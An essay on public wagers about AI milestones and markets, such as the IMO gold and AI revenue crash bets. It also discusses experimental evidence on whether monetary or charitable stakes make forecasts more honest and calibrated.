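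Christiano had addressed the difference between the other two wordings before the result. In a comment under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said he hoped to settle the bet on "An AI built before the IMO is able to get a gold", because that was what he had been predicting. A trader on the same question reported that Christiano would concede whether the proofs were in formal or ordinary language. Both statements made it easier for Christiano to lose. Under those terms, Yudkowsky earned his bit of credit.

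The event had become much less surprising by then. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written just before the 2025 contest, points out that AlphaProof had already helped to solve four of the six problems in 2024. Moving from four to five in a year looks fairly smooth, so the gold is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view that progress is erratic. Still, both men's 2021 forecasts leaned towards slower progress than occurred. Christiano had said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Few bettors write down beforehand how losing would change their beliefs, but doing so makes the result more useful than arguing afterwards about what the bet meant.

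Other people did stake money on the same event. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet against Michael Vassar, with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to adjudicate any dispute. The terms followed a Metaculus question but allowed private software. When OpenAI made its announcement, a reader posted the news under the bet. In another comment, someone estimated a 30–35% chance that an AI would win without training on earlier contest questions. Human contestants practise on old problems too, so training on them seems a weak objection unless the model had also seen the new ones.

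Bets about mathematical research will probably be harder to settle than bets about a contest. Besiroglu has also bet with Litt, the mathematician who questioned the proof task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, about papers written by AI. The forecaster behind *Hurtling through 2026* made a prediction on a similar subject, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In mid-2026 she decided that it had clearly failed. When she came to score it, she found the evidence more ambiguous than she had assumed, so if she had bet on it, she might have paid too soon.

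### The crash that hasn't come

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Ellen staked $5,000 on a crash against Abramovitch's $25,000, so the break-even probability was 16.7%. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives Ellen's probability of a crash as about 25% and Abramovitch's as about 4%. Ellen therefore expected to gain 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500, and Abramovitch expected to gain $3,800.

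A crash requires at least two of three companies to fall below a threshold. For comparison, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives OpenAI's revenue as an annual rate. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) does the same for Anthropic, citing one source. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026) gives Nvidia's revenue for a single quarter.

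| Company | Level that counts towards a crash | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Under $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026 | An annual rate of over $20 billion in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Under $400 million in 2025 or 2026 | An annual rate of over $65 billion by the end of July 2026 |
| Nvidia's data-centre business | Under $8.5 billion in any quarter to the end of 2026 | $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 |

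An annual rate is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rather than the amount a company earned in a year, but the difference hardly matters here. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $1.7 billion a month, which is more than its threshold for the whole year. Anthropic's rate works out at $5.4 billion a month, over thirteen times its yearly threshold. Even if both companies collapsed in October 2026, their revenue for the year would be too high to count as a crash, and Nvidia alone can't produce a crash under the terms. Ellen has in effect lost, although the deadline is almost three months away.

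In the comments, he had already lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to one in eight, because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. At that probability his expected loss was $1,250, but he said he was "naturally sticking to the commitment".

The terms never fit Ellen's view well. He thought a crash was likely by 2029 rather than 2026, and expected it to begin with investors, perhaps while customers kept paying for their subscriptions. So he could lose the bet even if AI start-ups lost most of their funding. He had first proposed measures of investment, including a fall in venture-capital deals and a drop in Anthropic's valuation. Abramovitch worried that interest rates or tariffs could change these for reasons unrelated to AI. Ellen worried that a company's official valuation would stay high because it would avoid selling shares at a lower price, as homeowners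 often refuse to sell in a slump.

They compromised on revenue because it was public and easy to check. Ellen said he had accepted less suitable terms to get long odds, but 5:1 was not long enough to make up for those terms. A person who gave an investment crash a 50% chance by 2029 might reasonably give these three revenue thresholds only a few per cent by 2026, and should then have wanted 20:1 or more.

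### Who conceded and who paid

Put together, the cases contain two early concessions, both from the same side of one offer:

| Bet | Result | What the losing side did | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones | Lost, by concession | Conceded 33 months and 24 months before the 2026 deadline | Both men paid |
| Caplan's exams | Caplan far behind | Admitted his surprise but refused to concede | Caplan holds Barnett's $500 until 2029 |
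| Alexander's images | Alexander won on the agreed date | Vitor conceded after the test | Alexander asked for $100 |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano's IMO gold | Yudkowsky won on Christiano's wording | Christiano chose that wording in advance | None at stake |
| Ellen and Abramovitch's crash | Ellen can no longer win | Said early that he expected to lose | Ellen owes $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 |

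Conceding a bet early gives up expected value even when defeat is likely. In an even bet for $500 a side, a person with a 10% chance of winning gives up 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 in expected value by paying now. Barnett accepted that loss to end the arguments, and he gained a reputation for honesty that may well have been worth more than $100 to him. Caplan is entitled to wait in case he wins, and refusing to concede is a bad sign only if the loser keeps refusing after the terms are met.

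Claiming victory early is different from conceding early, because the person claiming it gives up nothing and asks the opponent to give up a chance of winning. Ana should be free to concede to Ben at any time, but a claim of victory by Ben should count only if Ana or the agreed judge accepts it. For a donation bet, they should also decide whether the charity may keep an early payment if later events reverse the result, since a charity can't easily return money it has spent.

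In each of these bets, the wider disagreement continued after the result. Barnett still expected a slow transformation, Caplan still bet against explosive growth, Marcus still doubted that image models understood anything, and Ellen still thought a crash fairly likely. Some of this is ordinary stubbornness, but Barnett and Ellen had both explained before they lost how the terms of their bets differed from their views.

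### Famous bets are not a random sample

In four of the five cases, the side expecting more from AI won or is far ahead, and in the fifth, the person betting on a crash has lost. These cases are not a representative sample, because people publicise bets that they have won or that ended in a surprise. The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) covered Caplan's exam bet because he had never lost a bet and suddenly seemed likely to. Newspapers have little reason to report that a sceptic won $100 because nothing much happened, and nobody keeps a register of private bets.

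Timing also distorts the record, because a bet that something *will* happen by a certain date can end early only if it happens. Suppose 100 pairs of people bet in 2022 on different AI milestones with a deadline of 2032, and half the milestones will occur, spread evenly over the ten years. By 2027 about 25 bets have ended, and the optimists have won all of them. The sceptics will win 50 bets, but not until 2032. Early concessions make the imbalance worse, since sceptics can see a milestone approaching, while optimists can keep hoping until the last day.

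Optimists can lose bets when the deadline is short. The Metaculus forecasters who gave image models a 90% chance of passing all five prompts in 2023 were wrong about the year, although a model passed 17 months later.

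## Experiments on money, charity and honest forecasts

People who challenge each other to bet on AI usually assume that a stake makes a forecast more honest. Most experiments on this use questions about American politics, because Democrats and Republicans often answer factual questions differently and have an obvious motive for doing so. If the difference shrinks when researchers pay for correct answers, some of it probably came from people supporting their party rather than saying what they believed.

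### Two dollars for a correct answer

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked national samples of Americans about matters such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They surveyed 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, both times while George W. Bush was president. In 2004, some people got $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, one group got $2 for each, a second read an appeal saying that accurate answers were "really important", and a third got neither.

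A Republican who made the economy sound better than it was made an error that flattered her party, and so did a Democrat who made it sound worse. The researchers measured bias as the share of flattering errors minus the share of embarrassing ones. These are the 2008 results for questions that didn't mention Bush:

| Group | Flattering errors | Correct answers | Embarrassing errors | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
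| No payment or appeal | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
| $2 for each correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

In the two surveys combined, payment cut the bias from 11.5 points to 6.1, or by 47%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction that runs from almost nothing to more than 10 points.

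The appeal worked about as well as the money and cost nothing, but it hardly raised the number of correct answers. People who read it gave less partisan answers because they made fewer errors that flattered their own side and more that embarrassed it. A stake might likewise stop a forecaster from habitually exaggerating AI progress, but his forecasts could still be badly wrong.

Payments and appeals also seemed to have about half as much effect when the questions mentioned Bush, though that difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for bets on AI, because a public bet usually shows which camp each side belongs to.

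### Bluffing, guessing and being wrong

People who give the answer that flatters their party may know it is false, may have no idea, or may sincerely believe it. Paying for correct answers exposes only the first group. Those with no idea can still guess in their party's favour, since they expect to earn as much from that guess as from any other.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) dealt with this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* by also paying people to say "don't know". Suppose a question has three possible answers, a correct one earns $1 and "don't know" earns 40 cents. A blind guess earns about 33 cents on average, so someone with no idea should take the 40 cents. Someone who is 60% sure of the flattering answer should still give it, because she expects it to earn 60 cents on average.

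| What the person believes | No payment | $1 if correct | $1 if correct, 40 cents for "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows that the flattering answer is false | Flattering | Correct | Correct |
| She has no idea | Flattering | Flattering | "Don't know" |
| She is 60% sure of the flattering answer | Flattering | Flattering | Flattering |

Bullock and colleagues ran one experiment on an online sample in 2008 and another in 2012 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Prior and colleagues report that paying people for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties' answers by slightly more than half, and that paying for "don't know" reduced it further. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gap in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

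That conclusion is slightly too strong for the people in the middle row, because they weren't lying about a fact they knew. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, a critical review of this research, distinguish misreporting a belief from falling back on an answer that feels good. People who do the second would also do it outside the survey whenever they had to act on a guess.

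In the 2008 survey, the people who knew most about politics were the most biased when they had no reason to be accurate. Payments and appeals removed that extra bias but did not reduce bias among people who knew little. The well-informed knew a better answer but had chosen not to give it. If the same holds for AI, stakes should improve experts' public statements most and those of poorly informed enthusiasts least.

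A donation bet has no real equivalent of the 40 cents, though. Nobody pays AI commentators to say "I don't know", and a commentator who declines a bet may look evasive.

### Unfamiliar claims

Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar paid participants for correct answers on disputed subjects such as climate change and voter fraud. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes the reduction in the partisan gap as slight, while Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, put it at one third. Participants could also choose which news sources to consult, and those who could earn money were just as likely as the others to pick a partisan one, so even their honest answers could be heavily slanted if they read only news they agreed with.

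*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* reports four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party.

The headlines were about matters people might have heard of. For *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) chose 20 political statements that their 1,344 participants were unlikely to have seen before. According to *Sincerely misled*, Linköping University's summary of the research, 66–78% of the difference between liberals and conservatives remained when participants were paid for accuracy, and some people gave up more than $7 by sticking to their view.

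The last result is probably the best guide to forecasts about AI. No one knows whether an AI will run a profitable company in 2030, so paying forecasters can't get them to reveal the answer. They have to rely on their general outlook, as the participants did with unfamiliar claims.

### Tickets on Trump's return

Paying for "correct" answers has another weakness. Someone who believes a presidential election was stolen, but expects the researchers to disagree, may give the researchers' answer to collect the money. The gap between the parties' answers would then shrink without anyone revealing a sincere belief.

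Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this by letting people bet on the future. In late November 2020, when Donald Trump was still trying to overturn his defeat, they asked 932 Republicans who would be president on 21 January. They offered each person a ticket in a $100 draw. One kind of ticket could win only if Trump was president that day, and the other only if Joe Biden was. People who expected Trump and people who expected Biden could both accept this criterion, and Ana and Ben also need one they can both accept.

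With no money at stake, 26.6% predicted that Trump would win. When the same people chose tickets, 20.9% picked Trump's. The drop of 5.7 points suggests that about a fifth of those who predicted a Trump win didn't think it was the most likely outcome. But everybody answered the question without money first, and some may have picked the matching ticket to seem consistent.

In July 2021, when a rumour held that Trump would return to office by the end of August, Graham and Yair tested whether money changed people's predictions. They randomly assigned 4,885 people either to answer a plain question or to choose a ticket in a draw for $500. Among Republicans, 14.9% of those asked the plain question predicted his return, compared with 14.5% of those in the draw. From this and a follow-up question, they conclude that more than 90% of the Republicans who predicted his return were sincere.

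Two things make that figure less certain. If one winner was drawn from all 4,885 people, choosing the right ticket was worth about 10 cents on average, which may have been too little to make anyone choose carefully. Also, 8.3% of Democrats chose the ticket on Trump's return despite having no partisan reason to, so many of them were probably careless or confused. If Republicans were equally careless, only about six of their 14.5 percentage points reflected real belief in the rumour.

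The tickets also paid equal prizes, so a choice showed only which side of 50% a person was on, as an even-odds bet would. A Trump supporter might even have hedged by taking the Biden ticket as a consolation prize in case Trump lost, which would make a sincere person look insincere. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021), a study of climate protests, did not pay for accurate beliefs, partly because of this problem. It cites evidence that such payments can make answers less accurate or encourage hedging, depending on the details.

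In another test with a real future event, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Americans in March 2020 how many COVID-19 cases there would be in April. According to Graham and Yair, payment did not change the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' predictions.

### Waiting a year for the money

All these payments arrived soon after the answers. Rholes and Wabitsch made people wait a year, a delay closer to that of a bet on AI. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and 1,017 in March 2025, after Trump had replaced Biden, and 517 people took part both times. Everyone forecast inflation for the next 12 months and got $2 immediately. A year later, each person in the control group would receive another $4 whatever happened, while those in the other groups could receive up to $10 if their forecasts were accurate.

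The table shows the forecasts from March 2025, before participants saw any official projections:

| Payment for this forecast | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Democrats' median | Republicans' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't depend on accuracy | 14.9% | −1.6% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Depends on accuracy | 6.3% | −0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Rholes and Wabitsch report that payment removed about 70% of the gap between the parties, measured as how far one party's answers would have to move, on average, to match the whole spread of the other's. The gap between the medians fell by only 38%, from 3.2 points to 2.0, so much of the larger reduction came from people who stopped giving extreme answers.

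Some of those people may have been careless rather than partisan. Independents had no party to support, yet their average forecast in September 2024 was 8.4% without an accuracy payment and 3.4% with one. Rholes and Wabitsch suggest that independents may lean towards Republicans on the economy, but a simpler explanation is that the prospect of $10 made people read the question carefully. The paper is also marked as preliminary.

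By contrast, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study which found that partisans' different views of the economy after the 2024 election may have been sincere. Both results could be right, because people's views of the economy are different from their inflation forecasts.

Even so, the inflation experiment shows that a small payment can change a forecast even when the money is a year away. Longer delays should weaken the effect. When Rholes and Wabitsch set the payments, they assumed that people value money a year away at 80% of its face value. If the same rate applied every year, a $1,000 loss would feel like 0.8^5 × $1,000 = $328 at a distance of five years, and like $12 at 20 years. Most people probably don't discount distant years that steeply, and someone who bets publicly risks their reputation from the first day.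 But someone who signs a bet due in 2043 has little financial reason to be careful now.

### Does the money have to be real?

Many of the probabilities people use to judge AI bets come from sites where nobody risks cash. Manifold traders use play money, and Metaculus forecasters compete mainly for points.

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared prices for 208 American football games on TradeSports, where traders bet real money, and NewsFutures, where they bet play money and could spend their winnings on prizes. Prices on the two sites were about equally accurate, and both sets were more accurate than nearly all of the almost 2,000 people who forecast the same games individually in a contest. The researchers suggested that real money gives people more reason to look for information, while play money gives the most influence to those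 who have forecast well before, because nobody can buy more of it.

Traders in this study chose their own site rather than being randomly assigned to one, and those on NewsFutures could look up the prices on TradeSports. Football also gives traders plenty of statistics and a result every week. *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that the real-money market was significantly more accurate on subjects other than sport. Bets on AI look more like those subjects, so the football result only weakly supports treating a play-money price as a substitute for a cash one.

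### Working for charity

Imas (2014), in *Working for the "Warm Glow"*, compared how hard people work for a charity and for themselves. Participants squeezed a hand-grip device, and the harder they squeezed, the more money they earned for one or the other. When the sums were small, people squeezed harder for the charity than for themselves. Larger sums made them squeeze harder for themselves but had little effect on their effort for the charity, so the difference disappeared.

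Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, which would pay some forecasters in cash and others in donations and compare their accuracy, so any conclusion about donation bets has to combine results from other studies. The appeal in the 2008 survey reduced bias about as much as $2 did, so people don't need a personal profit to answer less defensively. Imas's result suggests that a small donation can motivate people at least as well as the same sum in cash. Together, these results make it likely that Ana would take a $100 donation bet about as seriously as a $100 cash bet.

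These results give less reason to think that a bettor would take a $10,000 donation bet much more seriously than a $100 one. If effort for charity depends on whether there is a donation and hardly on its size, large charitable stakes mainly attract attention. However, Imas's participants never risked their own money, and a bettor who loses and has to give away $10,000 that she would otherwise have kept will certainly notice the size of the stake.

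Squeezing a handle is also a poor model of forecasting. Trying harder produces a stronger grip, but a forecaster who works harder on a bet may only find better arguments for what she already believed.

### An hour of training

The studies above are about what people report. Calibration also depends on how good their private estimates are. The main evidence that people can improve those estimates comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that entered a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe the project's first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

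The team randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in groups. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates and watch for common biases. Volunteers then forecast events such as elections, treaties and conflicts, and could update their probabilities until each question closed. They got a fixed payment for taking part, whether or not they were right.

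Training and teamwork each improved calibration and made forecasters better at giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't. Chang and colleagues (2016) later reported that, over four years of the tournament, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6–11% better than untrained ones. The project also put its best 2% of forecasters into elite teams, which did better still. Because these forecasters had already proved their skill, their results don't show what an ordinary bettor could achieve.

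A 6–11% improvement in Brier score can reflect a large change in the probabilities. If an event has a 50% chance, a forecaster who says 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and one who says 65% has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.15² = 0.2725. Correcting the 15-point error improves the score by only 8%. An error of that size could easily put somebody on the wrong side of a bet at 4:1, where the break-even probability is 20%. If Ana thinks an event has a 30% chance when the true figure is 15%, she will bet on it and lose on average.

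Ana could take the same training before her next bet with Ben, but she would find it harder to apply. Elections and treaties have long histories, while people often disagree about the right comparison for AI. Caplan's base rate for overhyped technologies, for example, did not prepare him for GPT-4's exam marks. Forecasters learn in training to look for similar cases, but the training can't settle whether AI is more like the typical overhyped product or like electricity.

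The tournament's volunteers also got practice, because they answered many questions and learned most of the results within months. A bettor who has to wait until 2030 for one result can't use it to correct her forecasts in the meantime. Ana and Ben could add small bets that settle every few months, on benchmark scores or release dates, but that practice may not make either of them better at forecasting a transformed economy.

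### Betting in front of an audience

Survey respondents and tournament volunteers answered in private, while people who bet on AI usually do it in front of readers who share their views. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* suggests that this difference matters. In one of its experiments, people became worse at telling true headlines from false ones when they were paid to identify headlines their political allies would like. A writer whose subscribers expect scepticism about AI has a similar incentive, and it may be worth more than the stake. If he bets $1,000 against AI progress and the bet brings in $5,000 in subscriptions, he profits even if he is sure to lose.

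An audience can also make people careful, since a public loss is embarrassing and opponents will keep bringing it up. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the bettor's followers care more about accuracy or loyalty. None of these experiments measured that for people with a public reputation.

In the experiments, researchers chose at random who would be paid for accuracy, so they could compare similar people with and without the money. In real bets, people decide for themselves whether to take part. Musk could ignore Marcus's offer and go on making forecasts, and people who bluff about AI have every reason to do the same. An offer to bet may therefore improve public debate by showing who won't accept it, even if the stake doesn't change the forecasts of those who do. But as Grilo's offer showed, people also refuse bets for good reasons, so a refusal doesn't prove that someone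 was bluffing.

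## What bet results show about calibration

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether regulators will approve a drug designed entirely by an AI system by the end of 2030. Ana's honest estimate is 60% and Ben's is 20%. If regulators approve one by then, the evidence favours Ana's forecast by 3 to 1, the ratio of those two probabilities. If they don't, the evidence favours Ben's by 2 to 1, because he gave that result 80% and she gave it 40%.

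Statisticians call these figures *likelihood ratios*. A reader who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right should be 75% sure of Ana's after an approval, or 67% sure of Ben's without one. The odds of the bet don't affect these percentages, because the calculation uses only the two forecast probabilities and the result.

### How many bets it takes

Suppose Ana and Ben bet on a long series of unrelated events, with Ana giving each a 60% chance and Ben 20%, and that Ana is right, so the events happen 60% of the time. Each event that happens favors Ana's forecasts by 3 to 1, and each that doesn't favors Ben's by 2 to 1. Three of every five events typically happen, so after five bets the evidence favors Ana by 3 × 3 × 3 divided by 2 × 2, or 6.75 to 1. After ten bets, it typically favors her by 6.75 × 6.75, or about 46 to 1.

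Evidence of 20 to 1 would make an undecided reader about 95% sure. The number of bets needed to reach it depends mostly on how far apart the two forecasters are:

| Ana says 60%, and her rival says | An event that happens favours Ana by | An event that doesn't happen favours her rival by | Bets needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 | about 8 |
| 40% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | about 37 |
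| 50% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | about 150 |

The last column is calculated from the average evidence per bet, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the logarithms of the ratios can be added instead of multiplying the ratios. If the true rate is *P* and the rival's figure is *Q*, that average is *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*) + (1 − *P*) × ln((1 − *P*)/(1 − *Q*)). It is 0.382 when *Q* is 20% and 0.020 when *Q* is 50%. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and dividing 3 by these averages gives roughly 8 and 150 bets.

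Luck can still distort the result. With eight bets against a rival who says 20%, Ana needs at least five events to happen, and the chance of that is only 59%.

### Many bets on one trend

These numbers are right only if the events are unrelated, and the events in bets on AI progress seldom are. Suppose Ana's eight bets are all on things that language models will do if they keep improving at the present rate, and won't do otherwise. She gives the trend a 60% chance of continuing and Ben gives it 20%. If it continues, she wins all eight. Her probability was three times Ben's, so treating the bets as unrelated would mean multiplying eight threes together, which gives 6,561 to 1 in her favour. The correct figure is 3 to 1, because all eight bets depended on the same trend.

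Most cases fall between these extremes. A *correlation* measures how closely two events are linked. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always happen or fail together. If every pair among *n* similar bets has correlation *ρ*, their success rate is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) unrelated bets. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 bets count as about three, and even a thousand would count as fewer than four. A correlation of 0.05 would reduce 150 bets to about 18.

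Barnett lost his bet on the seven milestones because language models improved faster than he expected, and he is ahead in his exam bet with Caplan because of the same improvement. The loss and the probable win mostly reflect one development, so they are not two fully separate tests of his judgement.

Ana and Ben could reduce the overlap by betting on robots, electricity use and AI laws as well as test scores. They could also bet on how much a score rises each year, measured from the start of that year, so that one early surprise doesn't decide every later bet.

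### Winning often and being calibrated

A forecaster can win 90% of her bets and still be poorly calibrated. She was overconfident if she was 99% sure each time, and underconfident if she was only 60% sure. Someone who bets on long shots at 9:1 might win only one in five, yet make a good profit and be perfectly calibrated if she gave each a 20% chance. A win rate therefore means little without the odds, the probabilities and some idea of which bets the person refused.

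Caplan has the best-known record of any public bettor on economics and politics. In April 2016, he listed 22 bets, of which he had won nine, lost none and had 13 pending (Caplan, 2016). One of the wins was a bet on unemployment against the economist Tyler Cowen. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to settle public debates* (2016) calls the drop in the rate to 4.9% a clear victory for Caplan.

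| Bets Caplan had won | He risked | He could win | His break-even chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron Paul will not be the next US president | $200 | $1 | 99.5% |
| US inflation will not exceed 5% before 2016 | $100 | $3 | 97.1% |
| Six bets at even odds, on subjects such as the euro, the bank bailout and Donald Trump's candidacy | $20 to $100 each | The same | 50% |
| US unemployment will fall below 5% by September 2033 | $1 | $10 | 9.1% |

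If those break-even figures had been Caplan's true chances, he would have expected about five wins, and his chance of winning all nine would have been about 1 in 730. A reader asked whether anybody had accepted the bailout bet, and if nobody did, the figure is about 1 in 360. The first two rows barely affect these odds, because anyone would expect to win bets on such terms. Counting the bailout offer as a single $100 bet, Caplan risked $741 in total to win $454. The same reader pointed out that investors judge themselves by return on capital, not by how often they win.

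Odds are easy to misread after the event. Under the listed terms, Cowen risked $10 to win $1, so he needed to be 91% sure that unemployment would stay at 5% or above for twenty years. A commenter under a post by Caplan (2016) reversed the odds, defending Cowen by arguing that he needed only to think his chance of being right was above 9%.

Caplan's record was 20 wins out of 20 in January 2020, when he published a full inventory of his bets on Econlib (2020), an economics website. In 2023, Barnett put it at 24 in a row. In *What a Bet Shows*, written after 14 wins, Caplan accepts that most single bets are "only marginally" informative, since a winner may be lucky and a loser may have offered foolish odds. But he compares a long record to a tennis ranking and thinks someone who wins every time "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment".

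Luck is a poor explanation for the record. According to another Econlib post, the odds against calling 20 coin tosses in a row are more than a million to one. Millions of people buy shares, so a few will have long winning runs by chance, but so few public intellectuals bet openly that chance is unlikely to produce such a run among them.

Choosing easy bets is a better explanation. With a 95% chance of winning each of 24 unrelated bets, Caplan would have had a 29% chance of winning them all. At 88% each, that chance drops to about 5%. The record therefore suggests that his typical chance of winning was above 88%, which is impressive because the bets were often at even odds. We can't tell from the record whether he was calibrated, because the list doesn't include how confident he was in each bet. He might have been 70% sure each time, or 99% sure.

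*Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a statistics blog, credits Caplan with good judgement about "what pitches to swing at". Caplan largely agrees. He explains in *Why I Think I Win My Bets* that he starts from long-run averages and rushes to bet when somebody treats an exaggeration as literal truth. Spotting overconfident opponents is a real skill, but it reveals less about how he would do on questions that somebody else chose. A commenter on the statistics blog noted that Caplan has never said how many bets he turned down, and one of Caplan's readers asked whether he would take a bet he thought he had only an 80% chance of winning.

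His bet on the European Union shows how much a perfect record can depend on details. In 2008 he bet that no large member would leave before 1 January 2020, and Britain left 30 days after that date. His readers disagreed about whether this was luck, since the original argument was about whether the union would collapse, and one departure is a weak test of that. If Britain had left a month earlier, he would have lost the bet, but his judgment of the union's prospects would have been no worse.

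The other is a climate bet from 2014, which he will almost certainly lose. He and Tabarrok bet that average global temperatures in 2015–2029 would be no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Their opponent, Yoram Bauman, tracks the result in his *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026). For Caplan to win, 2026–2029 would have to average more than 1.2°C cooler than 2015–2025.

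But Caplan risked $333.33 against Bauman's $1,000, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Suppose he gave himself a 40% chance and Bauman gave him 5%. His loss would then favour Bauman's forecast by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. It would end the streak and get plenty of attention, but it would be weaker evidence than one of Ana and Ben's bets. Caplan also declined Bauman's suggestion of an "exploding bet", where the stakes double every year until one side gives in, which would have shown how each man's confidence changed as the temperatures came in.

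### A tax on loose talk

People who favour public bets value them for making predictions precise as well as for measuring forecasters. The World Economic Forum article makes the simplest argument for this, that a commentator can say unemployment will "remain high for years" without ever being wrong, but has to define "high" and "years" before anyone will bet on it.

In 2012 the *New York Times*' public editor criticised its election forecaster, Nate Silver, for offering to bet on his own forecast. Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* quotes Tabarrok's reply that a bet "is a tax on bullshit", since it costs a bluffer more than an honest person. Suppose two commentators claim to be 90% sure of something, and someone asks each to risk $400 to win $100. The one who means it expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $400 = $50, while the one who privately thinks the chance is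 50% expects to lose $150.

Tabarrok also proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choosing his side at random and telling him only after the election. He thought this would make Silver care about accuracy and not about who won. But if Silver misstated a probability, he would be as likely to get the good side of the wrong odds as the bad side, so on average he would lose nothing. Misstating it would only make his result more variable, because his average squared gain or loss equals the square of the pot multiplied by his expected Brier score, which is lowest when he states what he believes. The plan therefore gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if he dislikes risk.

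The economist Robin Hanson defends betting by asking why anyone would resist it. In *Suspecting Truth-Hiders* he compares institutions that discourage tests of sincerity to a restaurant that hides its kitchen from an inspector. Cowen had argued that science, business and journalism had long succeeded mostly without personal bets, and that enthusiasts mainly enjoy seeing opponents humiliated. Hanson accepts that existing institutions deserve some deference but doubts that they are the best possible. Caplan answers the charge about humiliation in *The Silence of the Bets* by citing his "Bettor's Oath", a promise not to shame anyone who loses to him. He reasons that a losing bettor has more honour than people who never risk being wrong.

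Cowen also asks why people who can predict the future don't run hedge funds. Caplan convincingly replies in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* that knowing unemployment will fall doesn't help someone profit from buying shares if investors know it too, because share prices already reflect it. A bet needs only one opponent who disagrees. Similarly, a person could expect rapid AI progress and still think that Nvidia's shares are fairly priced.

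Caplan goes too far when he adds that refusing to bet at all shows that people know they don't know what they're talking about, because people also refuse for other reasons. His own *Truth Serum* describes how, in 1995, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider offered the economist Julian Simon a long list of new bets. Simon was willing to bet, and had already beaten Ehrlich in a bet on the price of resources, but he refused all the new ones because, he said, they weren't really about human well-being. Prominent people also get more challenges than they can answer. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, describes being bombarded with belligerent or offbeat ones and imagines that Cowen gets many more.

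Offering a bet can help show how confident someone is, even if no bet is made. A commenter on the statistics blog asks people who call something certain to risk $100 against his $10, and he finds that many of them mean closer to 70%.

### Bets that hide what people believe

Tabarrok's tax works only if money is the main stake. Suppose a commentator makes an even bet for $100 and values the publicity at $50 whether he wins or loses. He breaks even with a 25% chance of winning, so he can profit from a bet he expects to lose. With a $1,000 stake and the same publicity, he would need a 47.5% chance of winning. Small bets are therefore easiest to use as advertising, and most of Caplan's bets were for $100 or less.

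Readers of Caplan's posts disagree about whether reputation corrects for this. One argued on Econlib (2016) that the real penalty for a bad bet is public humiliation. Another replied that Caplan was "freerolling", because he gets praise for his foresight if he wins and for his courage if he loses. A commenter on Econlib (2010) inferred only that a professor who bets in public probably thinks the claim is more than about 60% likely. That seems sensible for even odds, though someone who bets for fun may be less confident.

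Colbourn's pay-first bet with Grilo drew a sharper objection. One reader thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a judgement about probabilities when the bettor expects to lose money but hopes the publicity for his cause will make up for it. A second reader agreed, adding that using bets as signals makes them a worse guide to what people believe. Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, given the chance that he would never repay and the returns he hoped for from his investments. The first reader acknowledged that this bet was unusually public. That openness solves much of the problem for people who read the discussion, but a newspaper that reports only "€10,000 against €20,000" will still mislead its readers.

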